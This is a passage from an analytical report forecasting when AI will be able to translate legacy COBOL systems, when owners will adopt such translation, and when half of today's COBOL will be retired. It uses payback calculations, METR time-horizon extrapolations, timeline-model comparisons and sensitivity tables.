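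The longest delay in the report is at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth began in 2017 and uses a commercial product. The department installed it at five medical centres, then paused the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the product didn't meet their expectations. In March 2025 GAO found that staff at those five sites were still generally dissatisfied. A better code translator would have made no difference to this attempt because it didn't involve translating the old code.

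Congress may at least improve the data. The Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026, a bipartisan House bill, would make agencies list every legacy system they use and write five-year plans to update or retire them, according to CGI (2026). A replacement forecast needs two such lists, taken a few years apart. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

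### When AI makes the old system cheaper to keep

AI also makes it easier to keep an old system. An agent that can explain a COBOL program to a translator can also explain it to the programmer who maintains it, so the shortage of people who know the code, one of the main reasons to migrate, matters less. Thomas makes this argument for IBM, and the company has since built products around it. In September 2026 it released COBOL Elevate, a tool that analyses existing COBOL programs and makes them run faster, sometimes without changes to the source code. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems because replacing the system is harder*, sees the tool as part of a shift towards gradual modernization, in which a company keeps the stable core and lets new services call it.

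Whether AI speeds up replacement or delays it depends on which costs fall most. A simple payback calculation shows this:

```
payback in years = cost of migration / (yearly cost of old system − yearly cost of new system)
```

The amounts below are invented:

| What AI makes cheaper | Migration | Old system, per year | New system, per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100m | $30m | $10m | 5 years |
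| Only the migration | $50m | $30m | $10m | 2.5 years |
| Everything, by half | $50m | $15m | $5m | 5 years |
| Everything, but the old system most | $50m | $12m | $5m | 7.1 years |

If AI halves every cost, a migration takes just as long to pay for itself as before. Replacement becomes more attractive only if AI cuts the cost of migrating by a larger percentage than it cuts the yearly saving.

AI probably doesn't remove the financial case for leaving a mainframe. Much of the yearly cost is hardware and software licences, which AI doesn't make cheaper, and models still help more with modern languages than with COBOL. IBM argues that the machine is worth its price, and a study it published in November 2026 estimated the added value of a widely used mainframe at $95 million in the first year, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *IBM beziffert Mainframe-Vorteil auf ein KI-Jahresbudget* (2026). IBM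 has an interest in a high estimate, so a bank would do better to compare its own bills.

Budget figures don't show how much migration would save. PYMNTS reports that banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running, and US agencies planned to spend 79% of theirs, or about $83 billion, on operations and maintenance in fiscal 2025. But GAO points out that nobody knows how much of the government's spending goes to legacy systems, and new systems need maintenance too.

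Companies struggle to find both people who know the old systems and people who can move them to new ones. In a 2025 survey by Kyndryl, which runs and modernizes mainframes for clients, 70% of the senior managers who responded had trouble finding people for mainframe modernization. Nordqvist notes that they mentioned AI, cloud and integration skills more often than old programming languages. AI that replaces retired COBOL programmers therefore helps a bank keep using its mainframe, but doesn't solve the shortage of people it needs to migrate.

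Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to wait. In the table's first row, another year on the old system costs $20 million more than a year on the new one would. If the bank expects the migration to cost $50 million next year instead of $100 million, waiting saves it $30 million overall. Waiting makes sense only while the migration's total cost is falling quickly. Once translation is nearly free, most of the remaining cost is data conversion, testing and the switch-over, and a better model next year may not reduce those by much.

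Waiting is also risky when owners can't secure their existing systems. Seven of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had known security vulnerabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency can't fix some of the vulnerabilities in its 51-year-old system without modernizing it, and it doesn't plan to finish that work until December 2028.

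## Combining capability, checking and adoption in one forecast

Each of the three milestones needs a question precise enough that two people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer once the evidence is in. One possible set looks like this:

| | Capability | Use | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | When can AI translate large COBOL batch systems to Java unaided? | When do most new COBOL migrations leave most of the translation to AI? | When is half of today's COBOL out of service? |
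| Size | Ten systems of about 250,000 lines each | Projects of at least a million lines | All COBOL in production at 20 named organisations on January 1, 2027 |
| Reliability | At least eight systems match every output in a year of hidden records | Owners accept at least 80% of the AI's lines unchanged | The replacement has run for a year without the old code |
| Human work allowed | Preparing the records and starting the run | Any amount of planning, review and testing | Any |
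| Source for the answer | A published test by someone who sells neither models nor migrations | A yearly survey of randomly chosen owners, with a follow-up when projects end | Two audited inventories |

The capability question uses ProgramBench's all-or-nothing rule to grade each system. Ten systems are a small sample, so a model with a true success rate of 70% would pass at least eight of them 38% of the time, and dozens of models will try. The winner should therefore have to repeat the result on ten new systems.

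Nobody runs such a test yet. Vals AI comes closest, but its COBOL systems are much smaller and it has already replaced the first version of its benchmark. A forecaster should say in advance how the forecast will be settled if no suitable test exists, for example by three judges using public evidence.

### How timeline models combine uncertain inputs

Suppose a forecast multiplies the time horizon's doubling time by the number of doublings needed, and both numbers are uncertain. Multiplying their highest values gives a very late date, but both are unlikely to be that high at once, so the result exaggerates the uncertainty.

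A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates a date, and repeats the process thousands of times. Half of the dates fall before the median. Cutting off the earliest tenth and the latest tenth leaves an 80% range.

A fairly simple example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It forecasts when AI will automate AI research, not migration, but it shows how such models work. It has eight inputs, and for most of them the values near the middle of the range are the likeliest. In each run, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve:

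```
share = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))
```

Here *C* is computing power, *S* is the efficiency of AI software, and *E* is the level of *C* × *S* at which AI can do half of the tasks. The input *v* sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Across METR's range for *v*, going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in *C* × *S*. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which speeds up research and improves *S* further. The model simulates this loop until the share of tasks AI can do passes 99%, and the median date for that is in 2032.

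The two most important inputs are *v* and how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. METR found that dates after 2036 require unfavourable values of both. The model draws the two values independently, so if slow automation and diminishing returns tend to occur together, the model underestimates the chance of late dates. METR describes the input values as educated guesses and thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

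The better-known AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. METR objects that one of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, can alone move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that redesigning the model also moved the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence had. Three months later, new data and revised inputs moved one forecaster's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

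People can also use the same model and disagree. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each chose inputs and then adjusted the result by judgement. Their medians for an AI that can replace a leading AI company's programmers were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident such an AI would exist ranged from April 2030 to October 2070.

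A simulation makes it easy to use new evidence, because a forecaster can discard the runs that don't match it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the matching runs, the median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete was February 2027. Their own forecasts, which also used simpler methods, moved to 2027.

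An observation that unlikely, though, may mean the model is wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. The evidence was also hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### A forecast with replaceable inputs

A migration forecast can be much simpler than these models. The one below uses eight main inputs, and readers can change any value they disagree with.

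| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 3.6 months | Measured by METR |
| Today's 80% time horizon | 4.8 hours | Estimated from the 50% horizon |
| Longest piece of a 250,000-line system that nobody can split | 500 hours | Guess |
| Average program in a bank's system | 34 hours | One bank's average program length, at the speed guessed for Bun |
| Length of the first large AI projects | 17 months | Fiserv's project |
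| Time for most other owners to follow | 12 months | Guess |
| Share of COBOL retired per year now | 2% | Very rough inference from IBM's figures |
| Share retired per year once AI projects finish regularly | 8% | Guess |

**The capability date.** Two extrapolations disagree here. The first uses OpenAI's scores on Vals AI's translations between modern languages, which reached 67.5% in September 2026. If a system has 200 independent tests, an 80% chance of passing them all requires an average pass rate of about 99.9%. In logits, at the recent slope:

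```
(6.91 − 0.73) / 0.32 ≈ 19 months after September 2026 = April 2028
```

The second starts from the 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. A 500-hour piece is about three months of work for one person, and the whole system would take about 2,800 hours:

```
log2(500 / 4.8) × 3.6 ≈ 24 months after November 2026 = November 2028
```

The score method does not account for program size, and pass rates have fallen sharply on larger programs. The horizon method leaves out the help an agent gets from comparing its output with the old program's. Leaving out size seems more serious, so the horizon date gets twice the weight of the score date, which gives a combined forecast of September 2028.

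**The use date.** Because people check the work, AI only has to be good enough at single programs that reviewing its translations takes less effort than writing new ones. The forecast sets this threshold at 80% success on the average program:

```
log2(34 / 4.8) × 3.6 ≈ 10 months after November 2026 = September 2027
+ 17 months for the first projects to finish
+ 12 months for most owners to follow = February 2030
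```

The wait for finished projects is the easiest part of the forecast to dispute. Owners may copy a project as soon as it looks promising, especially if consultancies offer fixed prices, and projects using today's tools are already under way. Without the 17-month wait, the use date would be September 2028, the same month as the capability date.

**The replacement date.** If a fraction *r* of the remaining code retires each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Setting this to one half gives:

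```
t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)
```

| Retired per year | Half is gone after | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 82% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 20% |

Nobody has measured *r*. Customers with about 15% of IBM's mainframe capacity are reducing theirs. If they cut it by an eighth each year and other customers stay level, total capacity falls by about 2% a year. Capacity isn't the same as code, so the 2% is a placeholder. The later rate of 8% is a little above the rate at which US agencies finished the ten modernizations that GAO tracked, which was 6% a year.

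The higher rate shouldn't start on the use date, because projects that begin in February 2030 won't retire any code until they finish. With another 17 months for that, it starts in July 2031:

```
share left in July 2031 = 0.98^4.6 ≈ 0.91
years from then to half = ln(0.91 / 0.50) / −ln(0.92) ≈ 7.2
```

Half of the code is then gone by late 2038. Each year of delay in the use date pushes this back by only about nine months, because some code retires in the meantime.

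### How far each input moves the dates

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. A minus sign means earlier.

| Change | Capability (September 2028) | Use (February 2030) | Replacement (late 2038) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 2 or 7 months | −10 / +21 months | −5 / +10 months | −0.3 / +0.6 years |
| COBOL time horizon three times METR's, or a tenth | −4 / +8 months | −6 / +12 months | −0.4 / +0.8 years |
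| Required reliability of 50% or 99% | −7 / +17 months | −9 / +21 months | −0.6 / +1.3 years |
| Adoption takes 12 or 48 months in total, instead of 29 | None | −17 / +19 months | −1.1 / +1.2 years |
| Checking costs half or twice as much | None | −3 / +7 months | −2.0 / +3.7 years |
| Later retirement rate of 15% or 5% | None | None | −3.5 / +4.5 years |
| A serious failure stops new projects for 18 months | None | +18 months | +1.1 years |
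| A security rule forces owners to act | None | −6 months | −2.9 years |

The doubling time affects the capability date most and the replacement date hardly at all. Even if horizons doubled every two months, half of the COBOL would still be in service in early 2038, unless the same progress also made checking easier or led owners to migrate sooner. If the retirement rate never rose above 2%, the replacement date would be 2061.

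Smaller disputes about METR's measurements barely matter here. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to at most two months of progress at the current pace.

The forecast assumes that checking takes 40% of a project's time and that the people who do it are scarce. Halving the checking time shortens each project and lets the same people finish more projects, which raises the later retirement rate from 8% to 10%. Doubling it lowers the rate to 5.7%.

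Some early evidence supports the cheaper case. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes agents that search for inputs to reach untested parts of a COBOL program, then compare its results with those of the Java version. On a program resembling production code, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches, and the two versions' results matched on every accepted test. But the largest program had 4,114 lines, about a sixtieth of the size in the capability question, and the method used stand-ins for the surrounding systems.

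The last two rows describe possible events. The failure row assumes a failure like TSB's, caused by AI-translated code. The security row assumes that owners must retire systems they can't secure, which raises the later retirement rate to 12%. A rule requiring a person to approve every AI-written line would work more like the row for expensive checking and delay both dates.

If the low and high values are roughly the ends of 80% ranges, and the inputs are independent, their effects can be combined without a simulation by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the late end of the capability range:

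```
√(21² + 8²) ≈ 22 months after September 2028 = July 2030
```

The required reliability doesn't belong in this sum, because whoever writes the question chooses it. The sum also leaves out the failure and the security rule, because each needs its own probability.

| Milestone | Central date | Rough 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | September 2028 | October 2027 to July 2030 |
| Use | February 2030 | July 2028 to April 2032 |
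| Replacement | Late 2038 | 2034 to 2044 |

These ranges are probably too narrow. Fast progress in AI would tend to make checking cheaper and owners more willing to migrate at the same time, so the inputs aren't independent. The forecast also assumes that people keep doing much of the checking, which may not last. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If they are right, the capability date falls near or before the start of its range, and the retirement rate could go well above 15%, though budgets, approvals and schedules would still limit it.

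### Which early results should change the forecast

Forecasters should write down in advance which results would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for AI forecasts in general, and one of their examples of such a result is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks.

METR's time horizon in November 2027 would be a good basis for revising the capability date. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 270 hours by then if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 90 if it doubles every seven months. A result near 90 would move the capability date to around mid-2030. METR may struggle to measure horizons this long by then, so a direct test on COBOL would be even better.

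Under the score method, the best model should fully reproduce about half of the programs on a benchmark with 200 tests per program by the end of 2027. If it reproduces only a tenth by then, the forecaster should drop the April 2028 date and rely on the time horizon.

If progress is only slower than expected, the forecast needs a smaller correction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as an earlier scenario had predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%. If COBOL translation also advanced at 75% of the forecast pace, the 22 months to the capability date would become 29, and the date would move to April 2029.

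The most useful early evidence for the replacement forecast would be the staff hours spent on the first few large COBOL systems that AI translated and companies then ran for a year. These figures would show whether the staff time needed for checking is closer to the low value or the high one, which changes the replacement date by almost six years. Even one such project would be informative if its owner had promised, before it started, to publish the figures.

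The retirement rate matters more than anything else in the table, but direct evidence on it will come late. Over two years, a 2% rate removes about 4% of the code and an 8% rate removes about 15%. Comparing two careful inventories taken two years apart could easily reveal the difference, but in this forecast the higher rate doesn't begin until 2031. Until then, the best available substitute is the share of mainframe capacity whose owners are reducing it. If that share doubled from 15% to 30% in 2027, and those owners made cuts of the same size, the current retirement rate would be about 4% and the replacement date would come about a year earlier.
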